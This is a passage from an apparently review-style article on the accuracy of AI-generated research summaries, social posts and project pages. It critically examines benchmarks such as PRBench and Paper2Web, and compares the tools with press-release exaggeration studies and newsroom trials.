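Personalized summaries gave readers more of the explanations they had asked for but scored lower on both measures of accuracy. For a summary with 20 restated claims, the faithfulness scores correspond to losing about half a claim without a profile, one with the structured profile and one and a half with the life story. Results for the other four models moved in the same direction with both kinds of profile, but the size of the change varied. With the structured profile, faithfulness fell by only 0.005 for Mistral and by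 0.054 for Qwen3 4B.

A claim received a factuality score of 0 if the five excerpts contradicted it or merely failed to cover it, so the low scores don't mean that half of the added explanations were false. For example, the explanation that a placebo is a dummy treatment would count as unsupported if the search returned five papers that use placebos but never define the word. Personalized explanations may be especially likely to fail this way because they use everyday examples and comparisons that medical papers are unlikely to contain. On a sample of 77 claims, GPT-5.2's verdicts matched the majority of three medical annotators 91 percent of the time. This agreement is reassuring about how GPT-5.2 applied the evidence, but it doesn't make up for evidence the search missed.

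The faithfulness score has the opposite weakness. Under the sorting instructions, a claim counts as a restatement only if the abstract explicitly supports it, and anything with "stronger wording" counts as an added explanation. If an abstract reports that a drug may reduce pain and the summary states that it does, the claim should be sorted as an added explanation, where it will score well if another paper in PubMed found that the drug works. A lost hedge or a widened scope could therefore leave the faithfulness score unchanged. Most of the studies in the earlier sections were designed to count these errors, but neither score isolates them.

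The prompts also differed, because those without a profile told the models to use only the content of the abstract, while those with a profile had no such rule and asked for explanations suited to the reader. Some of the drop could therefore come from permission to add things rather than from knowing who the reader is. The prompt in the last row of the table restored the rule and banned unsupported claims, but GPT-5.2 still scored 0.947 and 0.533. The missing rule is thus unlikely to explain the whole drop, though this prompt also encouraged definitions, examples and background, and a model can't easily follow both instructions.

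Research on chatbots in general suggests one possible mechanism. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) argues that a model's internal representations of the user and of the facts are entangled, so adapting to the user can distort a factual answer. If that holds for summaries, banning additions would not be enough, because the profile itself would contribute to the distortion. A direct test would be to give the model a profile but not allow it to adapt anything.

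Nobody in the study read these summaries. Participants read summaries generated with a different prompt, which was more permissive in one respect. If a reader had asked why something was so and the abstract gave no reason, the model had to say so and then give its best guess, labelled as a guess. *ReLay* gives no accuracy scores for those summaries. It concludes that personalization trades accuracy for understanding, but it measured the gain in understanding on one set of summaries and the loss of accuracy on another.

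### Biased framing

A profile can also lead a model to condescend to the reader or stereotype them. GPT-5.2 checked each summary for language that introduced or reinforced bias about a group of people. It found none in the summaries by GPT-4o or by GPT-5.2 itself. Among the smaller models, the highest rate was 6.5 percent, for Qwen3 4B with the life-story profile. With the same profile, the rate was 1.0 percent for Mistral and 0.7 percent for MedGemma. With the structured profile, Mistral's rate was 1.5 percent and the other two had none.

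Pooling these three models, *ReLay* reports that the odds of bias were 30.8 times as high with the life story as with the structured profile. Its percentages imply a ratio of about 5.6 if the models wrote equal numbers of summaries with each profile. Nearly all of the difference between the profiles comes from Qwen3 4B, a very small model. The researchers don't claim that the narrative form caused the difference.

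Even these rates deserve little weight. When four medical annotators reviewed a sample, GPT-5.2 agreed with their majority on only 60 percent of the summaries, while random guessing would produce about 50 percent agreement. The zeros for the larger models are the least informative, because a judge that misses subtle condescension would also report zero.

### Later experiments

Later work has mostly examined tools that let readers adjust a text themselves. In an early example, *Steering AI-Driven Personalization of Scientific Text for General Audiences* (Kim, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), 15 non-experts used a slider to set personalization from weak to strong. The tool drew on each person's hobbies, location and education to explain science through analogies, such as a baking analogy for harmful emissions from lithium-ion batteries. Some readers liked these, while others preferred short texts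 that referred only slightly to their own lives. Several said that reading more than one version helped them notice and correct a misunderstanding. This idea is promising because two analogies rarely mislead in the same place, but the evidence comes from interviews, and the study did not test comprehension.

In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) gave sixteen people, mostly academics reading outside their field, a slider that set difficulty at one of five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Thirteen liked the flexibility, but ten wanted the levels to be more distinct. The researchers then had five model setups answer 98 scientific questions at all five levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best on jargon, increased the share of unfamiliar words at every step for 46 percent of the questions, and the amount of information at every step for 33 percent.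 Five versions in random order would be in the right order less than 1 percent of the time, so the model was clearly responding to the level labels. Still, for most questions at least one "harder" version had less jargon than the one below it. Length, by contrast, nearly always increased with the level.

Telling a model to write for a senior researcher doesn't guarantee a more technical text. Anyone who runs an experiment on matching, or sells a product that does it, therefore has to measure how technical each version is before drawing conclusions from how readers respond. August and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with GPT-3, whose summary for a second-grader sometimes used harder words than the one for a seventh-grader. They solved it by generating 14 versions and using a separate program to pick the simplest and the most complex.

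Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CWF*, built the matching into the system instead of the prompt. Their software writes popular science for children, teenagers and adults by blending a network trained on audience style with one trained on subject knowledge. The system learned from examples how to weight the two, giving the style network 69 percent of the weight for children and 18 percent for adults. Because simplification raises the risk of distortion, the system also checks the draft's claims and revises doubtful ones. Language models and human annotators scored the articles for how well they suited their readers. It is still unknown whether children understand the articles correctly.

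*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a study of conversations about money, used the design most needed in studies of research summaries. It compared replies matched to a person's self-reported level of financial knowledge with replies pitched at least three levels above or below it. People who got replies below their level moved 28.65 points less towards correcting a misconception than people who got matched ones. That fits the finding that knowledgeable readers skip parts of an easy summary. But the study measured change of belief after an argument, which is different from understanding a paper, and a summary that shifts beliefs strongly does not always state the evidence correctly.

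Language models assign most of the accuracy and suitability scores in this area, and there is direct evidence that they miss errors. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a tool that writes personalized research reports. The tool beat its competitors in a standard evaluation with simulated users and LLM judges, but when the researchers interviewed real users of an online version, they found nine kinds of error that the judges could not detect.

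## Systems that write research threads and project pages

The tools in the previous section write for people who already want to read about a study. A thread or project page also has to attract people's attention, and several research groups have built systems to do this. *AutoPR* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAgent, which turns a computer science paper into a post for X or for RedNote, a Chinese social network. Its test set is called PRBench.

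One paper argues, based on the work of 20 AI researchers, that papers get fewer citations without promotion. But a paper counted as promoted if it drew media coverage or wide discussion within a month of its release. Good papers attract both discussion and citations, so the comparison can't show that posting about a paper increases its citations.

### How AutoPR builds a post

PRAgent divides the work among several *agents*, which are language models with separate prompts. The process has four main steps:

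1. **Extraction.** Software turns the PDF into text, and a model summarizes it, section by section if the paper is long. Other software cuts out the figures and tables and pairs each with the nearest caption.
2. **Drafting.** A model turns the summary into a structured draft, while another explains what each figure shows.
3. **Enrichment.** A model rewrites the draft as a social media post with an opening hook, hashtags and a call to action. Another decides where the figures should go.
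4. **Adaptation.** A model rewrites the post again to suit the platform's tone and format.

The drafting prompt calls for the research question, the contributions, the method, and the results with their implications. It has no part for limitations and tells the model not to add unnecessary sections. A limitation could still appear among the results, but the prompt also requires confidence, with the example of writing "The method validates..." instead of "The method seems to validate...". The instruction has no exception for papers whose authors were unsure. The invented Sift paper says its results "suggest" an improvement, and a model following this prompt would probably drop that word. Chen and colleagues leave out the sample post that goes with the prompt, and that sample may include a caveat.

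The final rewriting prompt for X includes the source text as well as the draft. The RedNote prompt includes only the draft and the figures, so the model is unlikely to restore a caveat lost in drafting. Both prompts call for a hook with a number in it. The examples are a 50 percent cut in a model's running time and a 30 percent boost in performance "with one clever trick", both without a stated baseline.

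No step compares the finished post with the paper. The description of a later prompt calls the draft "fact-checked", but none of the reported steps includes a fact check.

### When exaggeration wins

Chen and colleagues define the best post as the one that maximizes a weighted sum:

α₁ × fidelity + α₂ × alignment + α₃ × engagement

Fidelity is how accurately and completely the post represents the source paper, alignment is how well it fits the platform's style, and engagement is its likely appeal to the intended audience. The weights can't be negative, but Chen and colleagues don't give their values. They acknowledge that the three goals often conflict.

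Suppose an exaggerated post has ΔF points less fidelity than a faithful one, but ΔA points more alignment and ΔE points more engagement. It gets the higher total whenever

α₂ΔA + α₃ΔE > α₁ΔF.

PRBench's overall score, a plain average of 12 measures, gives an idea of the weights. Two measures concern fidelity, four alignment and six engagement, so the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and one point of engagement makes up for three points of fidelity. If the hook "One clever trick adds 9 points of accuracy" lowers the Sift post's fidelity by 12 points, the post needs a little over 4 extra points of engagement to outscore an honest one.

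PRAgent doesn't calculate this sum while it writes. But the overall score determines which system looks best, and anyone tuning a system to raise that score would have a reason to accept the tradeoff.

Some of the engagement measures make it easy to trade accuracy for engagement. For the hook, a plain statement of the topic earns 3 out of 5, while a "bold, counter-intuitive claim" counts towards a 5. In three other measures, two for engagement and one for alignment, an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) chooses between two posts without seeing the paper. One prompt has the judge choose the post that makes "a more compelling claim about performance", but the judge can't check a claim about Sift against its actual lead over the tuned baseline, which was 0.8 points.

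An alternative is to reject every post whose fidelity is below a threshold, then choose the most engaging of the rest. Whether faithful posts would lose many readers depends on how much caveats put people off, which research on press releases has examined.

### What the fidelity score counts

Half of the fidelity score comes from a checklist of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted one for each paper, an expert corrected it, and three more experts gave each fact a weight from 1 to 5. An LLM judge then gives the post a mark v between 0 and 1 for each fact, and the score is

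checklist score = Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Suppose the checklist weights add up to 40 and the post misses only a caveat of weight 2. Its checklist score is 38/40, or 95 percent. The omission lowers fidelity by only 2.5 points, because the other half of fidelity scores the title and authorship. It lowers the average of 12 measures by about 0.4 points, which a 5-point gain for better hashtags would cancel out. This assumes the caveat is on the checklist. The lists are meant to capture a paper's core contributions, and omitting a caveat that isn't listed doesn't lower the score.

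To prevent this, each essential item (scope, certainty, caveats and baseline) would need its own minimum score, so that a post missing any of them fails. A minimum for total fidelity wouldn't be enough, since a post that is perfect apart from the missing caveat still scores 97.5. A larger α₁ wouldn't solve the problem either, since it would have to be more than 40 times the other two weights combined to ensure that no gain elsewhere could outweigh a loss of 2.5 points.

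In the title and authorship half, a post that uses the paper's exact title gets 3 out of 5 for its title, the mark the guidelines assign to titles that are "accurate but dry". An accurate and catchier version gets 5. If the benchmark converts these marks to percentages by dividing by five, using the exact title lowers fidelity by 10 points, four times as much as leaving out the caveat.

The scoring mostly doesn't penalize false claims added to a post. The judge rates how well the post covers each listed fact, one at a time. A post that wrongly says "Sift beats a tuned baseline by 8 points" should lose marks if the true gap is on the list, but one that says "Sift works in every language" loses none unless the list includes the English datasets. The title guidelines penalize a misleading headline, but no measure checks the post for claims that the paper doesn't support.

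### Benchmark results

PRBench pairs 512 computer science papers from June 2024 to June 2025 with human-written posts about them on X or RedNote. Chen and colleagues compared PRAgent with a single prompt that asked the same model to write a post promoting each paper. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, for all 512 papers.

| Writer | Title and authorship | Factual checklist | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|
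| People | 53.3 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 49.7 | 29.3 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o, PRAgent | 66.3 | 45.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5, single prompt | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5, PRAgent | 67.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, single prompt | 50.8 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, PRAgent | 71.4 | 82.4 | 74.6 |

With PRAgent, 21 of the 23 models scored higher on the checklist than people did. A short post that makes one point accurately gets a low score because it leaves out most of the listed facts, so people's scores don't mean that half of what they wrote was wrong. PRAgent's sample posts are noticeably longer than those from the single prompt, and the paper doesn't adjust for length. The single prompt also included only the first 80,000 characters of each paper, so its posts could have missed results and limitations near the end of long papers.

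Chen and colleagues also classified the errors in 512 posts that a Qwen model wrote from the single prompt. More than 92 percent involved numbers, methods or terminology. This figure includes both omitted and incorrect details, and the classification has no separate category for caveats or baselines.

In one of their examples, the generated post does change the baseline. A paper on *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, criticized one kind of existing method because the model learns only from its own outputs. The post described this as a weakness of "Traditional Reinforcement Learning" in general. A reader would think the new method had overcome a weakness of the whole field.

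When Chen and colleagues removed the platform adaptation stage, fidelity fell from 70.8 to 62.9, more than when they removed either of the other two stages. The adaptation prompts include instructions to name the authors and write a catchy title or opening, which count toward the other half of the fidelity score. This is a more likely explanation for the drop than promotional rewriting making posts more accurate. The paper doesn't report the two halves separately for this test.

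People compared PRAgent's posts with human-written ones on overall quality, engagement and clarity. They preferred PRAgent's posts in 65 percent of comparisons and the human-written ones in 12 percent, and the rest were ties.

### The field test

The paper's most striking figures, a 604 percent increase in watch time and a 438 percent increase in likes, come from a ten-day test on RedNote. Chen and colleagues opened two new accounts with similar names and pictures. At noon each day, both accounts posted about the same recent paper, making 20 posts on ten papers. One account's posts came from PRAgent and the other's from the single prompt, both using GPT-5.

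| Measure | Single prompt | PRAgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,178 | 5,059 | 4.3 |
| Total watch time | 12,555 | 88,375 | 7.0 |
| Likes | 42 | 226 | 5.4 |
| Saves | 78 | 308 | 3.9 |
| Watch time per view | 10.7 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Likes per 100 views | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Saves per 100 views | 6.6 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

The last three rows, calculated from the totals above them, show that most of the gain came from reaching more people. Someone who opened a PRAgent post was only slightly more likely to like it than someone who opened the other kind, and slightly less likely to save it.

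Part of that reach may come from the pictures. The control posts always showed a screenshot of the paper's first page, whereas PRAgent chose figures from the paper. Each version was also posted from only one account, so luck with RedNote's recommendations could explain much of the difference. A fairer test would use the same pictures for both versions and spread the posts over many accounts.

Chen and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of the 20 posts, so the test can't show whether the extra attention went to true claims. One sample post they print, written by PRAgent for RedNote, is about *quantization*, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. The post is titled "4-bit = full of traps!" Further down, it reports that accuracy drops by less than 4 percent when only the model's weights are stored in 4 bits. The large losses came from also storing the model's intermediate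 results that way. Someone who read only the title would be misled about storing just the weights in 4 bits. The single-prompt post about the same paper calls 4 bits "the sweet spot" for weights.

In another pair of samples, PRAgent did better. Its post about an image generator identifies the kinds of rival that the generator beats or matches, while the single-prompt post gives most of the generator's scores with no comparison. Two pairs chosen by PRAgent's developers aren't enough to show which method is more accurate.

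*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) analyzed about 870,000 LinkedIn posts of all kinds and found that those with undisclosed AI use got more reactions and comments. This doesn't prove that AI caused the difference. If the link also holds for posts about research, authors will have an incentive to use AI writing tools whether or not the posts are accurate.

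### How ten papers became 512

The abstract of *AutoPR* reports gains in watch time and likes from a comparison "on PRBench". PRBench is a fixed collection of papers and posts with no viewers, so it can't produce watch time or likes. The gains came from a test with ten papers, but a sample post near the start of the paper, under PRAgent's name, introduces the same figures with "On our PRBench (512 papers)".

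The sample post also advertises "2.9x engagement". This figure is too low, because the smallest gain in the field test was 294 percent, or 3.9 times as much engagement.

The highlights on the system's project page, also titled *AutoPR*, claim the gains "over strong LLM and rule baselines", as does the paper's conclusion. But the field test had no rule-based tool, only a single, very simple prompt as a control. Further down, the page describes the RedNote test correctly but adds that both accounts "consumed identical model budgets". The paper says only that both used GPT-5, and a chain of agents would normally use more computing than one prompt.

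It isn't clear whether a person or a model wrote the page, but a summary that matched the abstract would repeat the abstract's mistake about where the numbers came from. A correct post needn't be much longer: "In a ten-day test on RedNote, PRAgent's posts about ten papers got 226 likes, against 42 for posts from a single prompt."

### Project pages

A project page has room for the caveats that a post leaves out. In *Paper2Web*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected 10,716 AI papers with author-made project pages and built PWAgent, which generates such pages automatically. PWAgent splits a paper into text, figures and links, and stores them in a database that a model can search. The model drafts a page, looks at screenshots of it piece by piece, fixes whatever looks wrong, and then reviews the page as a whole. These revisions mostly concern layout, balance and completeness, and none checks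 the page's claims against the paper.

The evaluation scored each page's links, its coverage of the paper's main sections, and how interactive, attractive and informative it was. Human raters gave PWAgent's pages 3.56 out of 5 for informativeness, compared with 3.86 for the authors' own pages.

A quiz tested how much of the paper each page conveyed. A model wrote 50 questions from the paper, and other models tried to answer them from a screenshot of the page. PWAgent's pages scored 4.04 and the authors' own pages scored 3.00. The researchers suspect that the authors' pages lost points because many use videos and animations, which a screenshot can't show. The quiz also covers only the subjects of its questions, so an invented claim about something else wouldn't lower the score.

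The researchers then subtracted a penalty for relying too heavily on text. They write that PWAgent has the highest score after this penalty, but their table puts alphaXiv, an existing website that uses language models to condense papers, slightly ahead (2.10 against 2.03). The penalty formula is also odd:

penalty = 5 / (1 + γD)

D is how far the page departs from an equal balance of text and images, and γ is a positive constant. As printed, the formula gives a perfectly balanced page the largest possible penalty. Either the formula or its description must be wrong, so the scores before the penalty are safer to use.

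### What AutoPage's checkers check

AutoPage, another page builder, seems to offer more protection. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting*, write that its "Checker" agents verify each step against the source paper to combat hallucination. The system plans up to five sections, writes the text, adds figures and tables, and then builds the web page. Authors can step in along the way. A page takes 6 to 15 minutes and costs at most about 20 cents, while ten doctoral researchers estimated that making one by hand takes about two hours.

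The printed prompts show a much narrower check. The content checker receives the paper, the page and the list of figures, but it reviews where the figures are, whether they fit the surrounding text, and how many tables there are. Its prompt allows it to suggest adding, moving or deleting figures and tables but forbids suggesting changes to the text. The model that carries out the suggestions has the same restriction. A second checker looks at image width, spacing and the size of text inside images. Ma and colleagues also mention a check of the initial outline but print no prompt for it.

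If the page included the false claim that Sift beat a tuned baseline by 8 points, neither checker could correct it. The content checker might remove the table with the right number, because it has to limit the number of tables on the page.

The planning prompt makes details about baselines more likely to be left out, because it rules out separate sections on related work and experiment settings. Machine learning researchers often use those sections to explain what they compared and how carefully they tuned it. The writer can still put these details in the results section, but no instruction requires it.

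Ma and colleagues tested the checkers by removing them. Without the content checker, "semantic fidelity" fell from 0.739 to 0.695. This measure compares each section of the page with the closest paragraph of the paper, using a program that turns both into lists of numbers representing their meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. Removing only the layout checker also lowered the score, to 0.708, although that checker doesn't check meaning. Random differences between runs or changes in the page's captions could explain both drops. The test doesn't show that the checkers catch false claims.

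Another of their measures rewards brevity at the expense of accuracy. Models answer questions about the paper using only the page's text, and the score is

A × ln C,

where A is the share of correct answers and C is how many times shorter the page is than the paper. Pages by Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone gave correct answers to 81 percent of the questions, and pages by Llama 3.1 to 41 percent. Because Llama's pages were far shorter, the two models got almost the same score, 1.276 and 1.270. When AutoPage ran on Gemini, correct answers fell slightly, from 81 to 79 percent, but the score rose to 1.591 because the pages became shorter.

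Ma and colleagues misreport this last result in their text. They describe an increase from 1.276 to 1.941 for AutoPage with Gemini, but their table shows that 1.941 is the score for AutoPage with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 1.786 without AutoPage. Pairing Gemini's starting score with GPT-4o-mini's final score more than doubles the gain. A page builder that copied this claim would repeat the mistake, and no AutoPage checker could change the wording.

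Twenty students gave AutoPage's pages an average score of 7.66 out of 10, higher than the pages of seven models working alone. The scoring guide mainly covers design, layout and whether everything displays properly. In a separate test, one round of human comments on a page raised its layout score from 2.15 to 3.10 out of 5. Ma and colleagues limited the comments to visual matters because people find these easier to judge than detailed corrections to the text. They therefore did not test whether authors would notice a wrong claim, although catching such claims is the main reason to want an author's approval.

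### No comparison with authors' own texts in use

None of these evaluations measures how often a post or page drops a baseline or replaces it with a weaker one. The examples above show only that it happens, including in texts about the systems themselves.

Authors may not represent their own papers more accurately than AI tools do. They want attention for their work, and many threads written by hand leave out limitations. Kong and colleagues surveyed work up to June 2026 and found no large study of these tools in use that establishes whether they misrepresent papers more or less than authors' own materials do. They recommend using the tools for drafts and leaving the final message to the authors.

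Much of the material for a first comparison of human and AI writing already exists. PRBench has 512 human-written posts, each matched to the paper it promotes, and *Paper2Web* has more than 10,000 project pages by authors. Researchers could generate an AI version of each, hide who wrote which, and have specialists check both against the full paper for scope, certainty, caveats and baselines. They would also need to count unsupported additions and compare texts of similar length, so that longer ones don't score higher just by including more facts. A later study could follow authors who edit AI drafts to see which errors they correct before posting.

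## Evidence from press offices, newsrooms and newsletters

Universities and journals publicized papers long before language models existed, mainly through press releases. Researchers have checked hundreds of these releases against the original papers, which makes it possible to compare a model's errors with human ones. In the same studies, they examined whether cautious releases get less coverage, which matters to anyone who tunes software for engagement.

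### How often press releases exaggerate

For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. They looked for three changes: more direct advice than in the paper, a stronger causal claim about a correlational study, and a conclusion about people from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, where saying wine is "associated with" cancer ranks below saying it "might increase" the risk, and saying it "increases" the risk ranks highest. They compared each release's headline and first two sentences with the strongest statement in the paper's abstract or discussion.

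Two later studies used almost the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from eight journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *The Lancet*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the university study with 348 newer releases. A dash marks a figure missing from the main text of the paper.

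| | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Releases that exaggerate** | | | |
| Advice | 40% | 23% | 51% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | – | 21% |
| **News with exaggerated causal claims** | | | |
| Release exaggerated too | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Release did not | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| **News with exaggerated advice** | | | |
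| Release exaggerated too | 58% | 46% | 49% |
| Release did not | 17% | 25% | 60% |

The percentages for releases are easy to misread because each covers only the releases to which that kind of exaggeration could apply. The 40 percent for advice in 2011 is 85 of the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or the news gave any advice. Those 85 are 18 percent of all 462 releases. The abstract of the 2014 paper overstates the scope of this finding by saying that 40 percent of "the press releases" contained exaggerated advice.

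Advice is also the least reliable of the three measures. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a study linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease. A press officer may sensibly add that people still shouldn't eat too much of it, and the coders would have to count that as exaggeration because the paper didn't mention it. Advice to doctors may also need rewording when the reader is a patient. This may be why, in the newer sample, exaggerated advice in news was no longer linked to exaggerated advice in releases.

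The causal claims provide a firmer standard. These press offices overstated cause in about a quarter of their releases on correlational studies, so a model with the same rate would have done about as well. Peters and Chin-Yee's results don't allow that comparison, because they mostly counted changes of tense. Making it would require applying the seven-level scale to model-written releases about the same papers.

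### What the link to news can show

In all three samples, about four in five news stories exaggerated a causal claim when the press release had done so, and far fewer did when it had not. The 2011 university figures imply that roughly 70 percent of the stories with exaggerated causal claims were based on releases that already contained one. Journalists therefore added some of the exaggeration, but most of it was already in the releases. Scientists usually approve these releases, and Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists.

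These studies are observational, so they can show an association but not that a release caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a journalist might independently overstate a paper on wine and cancer in the same way, even if the journalist never saw the release. This is unlikely to explain most of the association, since journalists are known to rely heavily on releases, but the studies can't separate the two explanations.

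Exaggeration seems to have brought little extra coverage. Among the 2011 university press releases, 57 percent of those with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50 percent of the others. The gaps for exaggerated advice and exaggerated conclusions about people were also 7 points. In the 2014–15 sample, the three gaps were 1, 12 and 9 points. None of the six gaps was statistically significant, and Bratton and colleagues conclude that exaggerating appears to bring no benefit.

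That is a little too strong. All six gaps favor the exaggerated releases, and each is compatible with a true advantage of 20 points. A Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. But journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage, 34 percent compared with 53 percent.

### A trial with nine press offices

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial of the effects of changing the wording of press releases. Nine British press offices sent in 312 draft releases on health research. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to receive one of two suggested changes, both, or only a harmless synonym such as "drink" for "beverage".

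The first change matched the wording of the headline and main claim to the type of study. Those about observational studies used "may" or "linked to", while those about experiments could keep "increases". The second change added a one-sentence caveat about whether the study could show cause and effect. Press officers could refuse the changes. For observational studies, they accepted 41 percent of the suggestions for headlines, 60 percent of those for main claims and 59 percent of the caveats.

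The researchers then analyzed 2,257 news stories in two ways. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press office took the advice. An *as-treated* analysis ignores the assignment and compares releases by their final content.

| News outcome | Change suggested | Not suggested | Release had it | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
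| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

Only the first two columns compare the groups as randomized, and they test the effect of *suggesting* a change. Of the three differences between them, only the 4-point rise in matching headlines was statistically significant. That rise came from the releases that got both kinds of suggestion, where the figure was 62 percent. For releases that got only the suggested change of wording, it was 49 percent, slightly below the 52 percent for the controls.

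The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but they too are associations. A press office that writes careful headlines may also promote different studies or deal with more careful journalists.

The randomized effects were small partly because the press offices had already become more cautious. Among releases on observational studies, 82 percent had a suitably cautious main claim when the researchers made no suggestion, and 91 percent did when they made one. Caveats had more room to increase, and suggestions raised the share of all releases with a statement about cause from 17 to 40 percent. If a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement when the release has one, and almost none add one otherwise, that 23-point rise should produce a rise of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. The large as-treated difference for caveats is therefore plausibly causal,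 although the trial doesn't prove it.

Caution did not clearly reduce news coverage. With or without suggestions to align the claims, 55 percent of releases made the news. For caveats, the figures were 53 percent with suggestions and 56 percent without, a difference that could be chance. But this is a weak test of caveats, because suggesting them led to caveats in only 23 more releases out of every 100. Even if a caveat cut a release's chance of coverage by 13 points, overall coverage would fall by only 3 points, the same difference that the trial couldn't distinguish from chance.

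Other evidence makes such a large loss of coverage unlikely. Releases that actually contained a caveat got more coverage than those that didn't (66 percent compared with 52), though press officers may have added caveats to the stories they expected to do well. Bratton and colleagues also describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither seemed to affect their choices, and they mostly gave the topic and the size of the audience as their reasons. Caution probably does little to reduce a press office's coverage. The same may not be true of a thread's reach, because people scrolling through a feed don't choose stories for a living as journalists do.

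Human accuracy has also changed over time. Caveats about cause appeared in under 10 percent of the offices' releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015, and in over 30 percent of the drafts they sent to the trial. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement after the 2014 study. Evaluations should compare current models with current press offices, because the figures from 2011 may be too easy to beat.

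### A year of tests at *Science*

The *Science* press team, part of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, sends reporters a weekly package of short research summaries. For about a year from the winter of 2023–24, the team had ChatGPT Plus summarize papers that its writers had already covered, and it published the results in September 2025. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, said in an interview for the Grammar Girl podcast episode *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that it included about 64 papers.

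The team gave ChatGPT three prompts for each paper: one for a general summary, one for a more precise but still accessible account, and one based on the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether they were compelling and whether they could go into the press package. The averages for the year all fell between 2 and 3. Eisenstadt thought this was "not too bad", but judged that the summaries would take more editing than they were worth.

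The most serious failure Eisenstadt describes in *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (The Last Word on Nothing, 2025) concerned a study of body mass index and psychiatric disorders. The study found a correlation between higher childhood BMI and schizophrenia that disappeared in adulthood, but ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." Eisenstadt says ChatGPT confused correlation with cause a few times. An editor would have to read the paper's methods to catch this error, which removes much of the time saved.

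ChatGPT called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team told it to stop, which was the only change the team made to the prompts. When asked to cover two related studies in one summary, it covered only one. Another summary was so inaccurate that the writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper. It did better on reviews and commentaries, which Eisenstadt explains by saying that their authors have already interpreted the research. She says ChatGPT was "transcribing", whereas science writers do "translating", by which she means explaining why a finding matters and how it fits with earlier research. At a conference in November 2024, the team had already reported that ChatGPT could summarize one main finding but struggled with complicated methods, according to Roldan in *ScienceWriters2024 panel interrogates concerns, potential, and shortfalls of generative artificial intelligence*.

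The ratings show that this team didn't want these summaries, but they don't measure how often the summaries were wrong, because a dull but accurate text could also get a 2. The raters knew which version was ChatGPT's, were comparing it with their own writing, and had reason to worry about their jobs. Eisenstadt acknowledges the bias but defends the choice of raters, arguing that only someone who knows the study will notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or doesn't mention mice. The writers also nominated some papers because they were controversial or full of jargon, which would make the test harder than summarizing the papers from an ordinary week. The models tested predate those that reason at length before answering, and the team has no firm plan to repeat the test.

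Eisenstadt called the schizophrenia headline a beginner's mistake, but human press officers strengthened causal claims in 21 percent of the 2011 journal releases on correlational research. *Science* was one of the eight journals in that sample, although the paper gives no separate figure for it. The test showed that an unedited model fell short of an experienced team with high standards. It is much less clear whether the model would have fallen short of an average university press office in 2011.

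### A newsletter for doctors

The newsletter Trial Files was designed from the start to use a model. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, describe 50 issues published between June 2023 and March 2025, each with three summaries of clinical trials for specialists in general internal medicine. Software finds new trials in five leading journals, an OpenAI model summarizes the abstracts, and a clinician checks every summary before it goes out.

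The researchers checked the accuracy of the model's summaries of 96 randomly selected abstracts. With the prompt "Summarize this abstract", 45 percent of the summaries correctly reported the sample size, 60 percent the blinding (who knew which treatment a patient got), and 76 percent the comparison groups. A longer prompt that listed the required details raised these figures to 85, 92 and 95 percent. A missing detail counted as an error, so much of the improvement probably came from telling the model what to include. Four of the 96 summaries added information that wasn't in the abstract.

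A later check covered 30 summaries from September and October 2025, by which time the newsletter had moved to GPT-4o mini. One annotator checked seven items in each summary for false or unsupported statements and found four: two about the comparator, one about the sample size and one about the main outcome. Zorcic and colleagues give a separate rate for each item, none above 6.7 percent, and call such errors rare. The share of summaries with an error matters more to a reader, and it was between 7 and 13 percent (two to four of the 30), depending on whether any summary had more than one error. This check also didn't count omissions.

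Neither check had a separate item for the size or direction of the result, so a summary could pass even if it said the wrong treatment did better. The figures also describe the model's text before clinicians reviewed it. The paper doesn't report how many errors the clinicians caught, so the error rate after review, the most useful number for anyone planning a similar newsletter, is still unknown.

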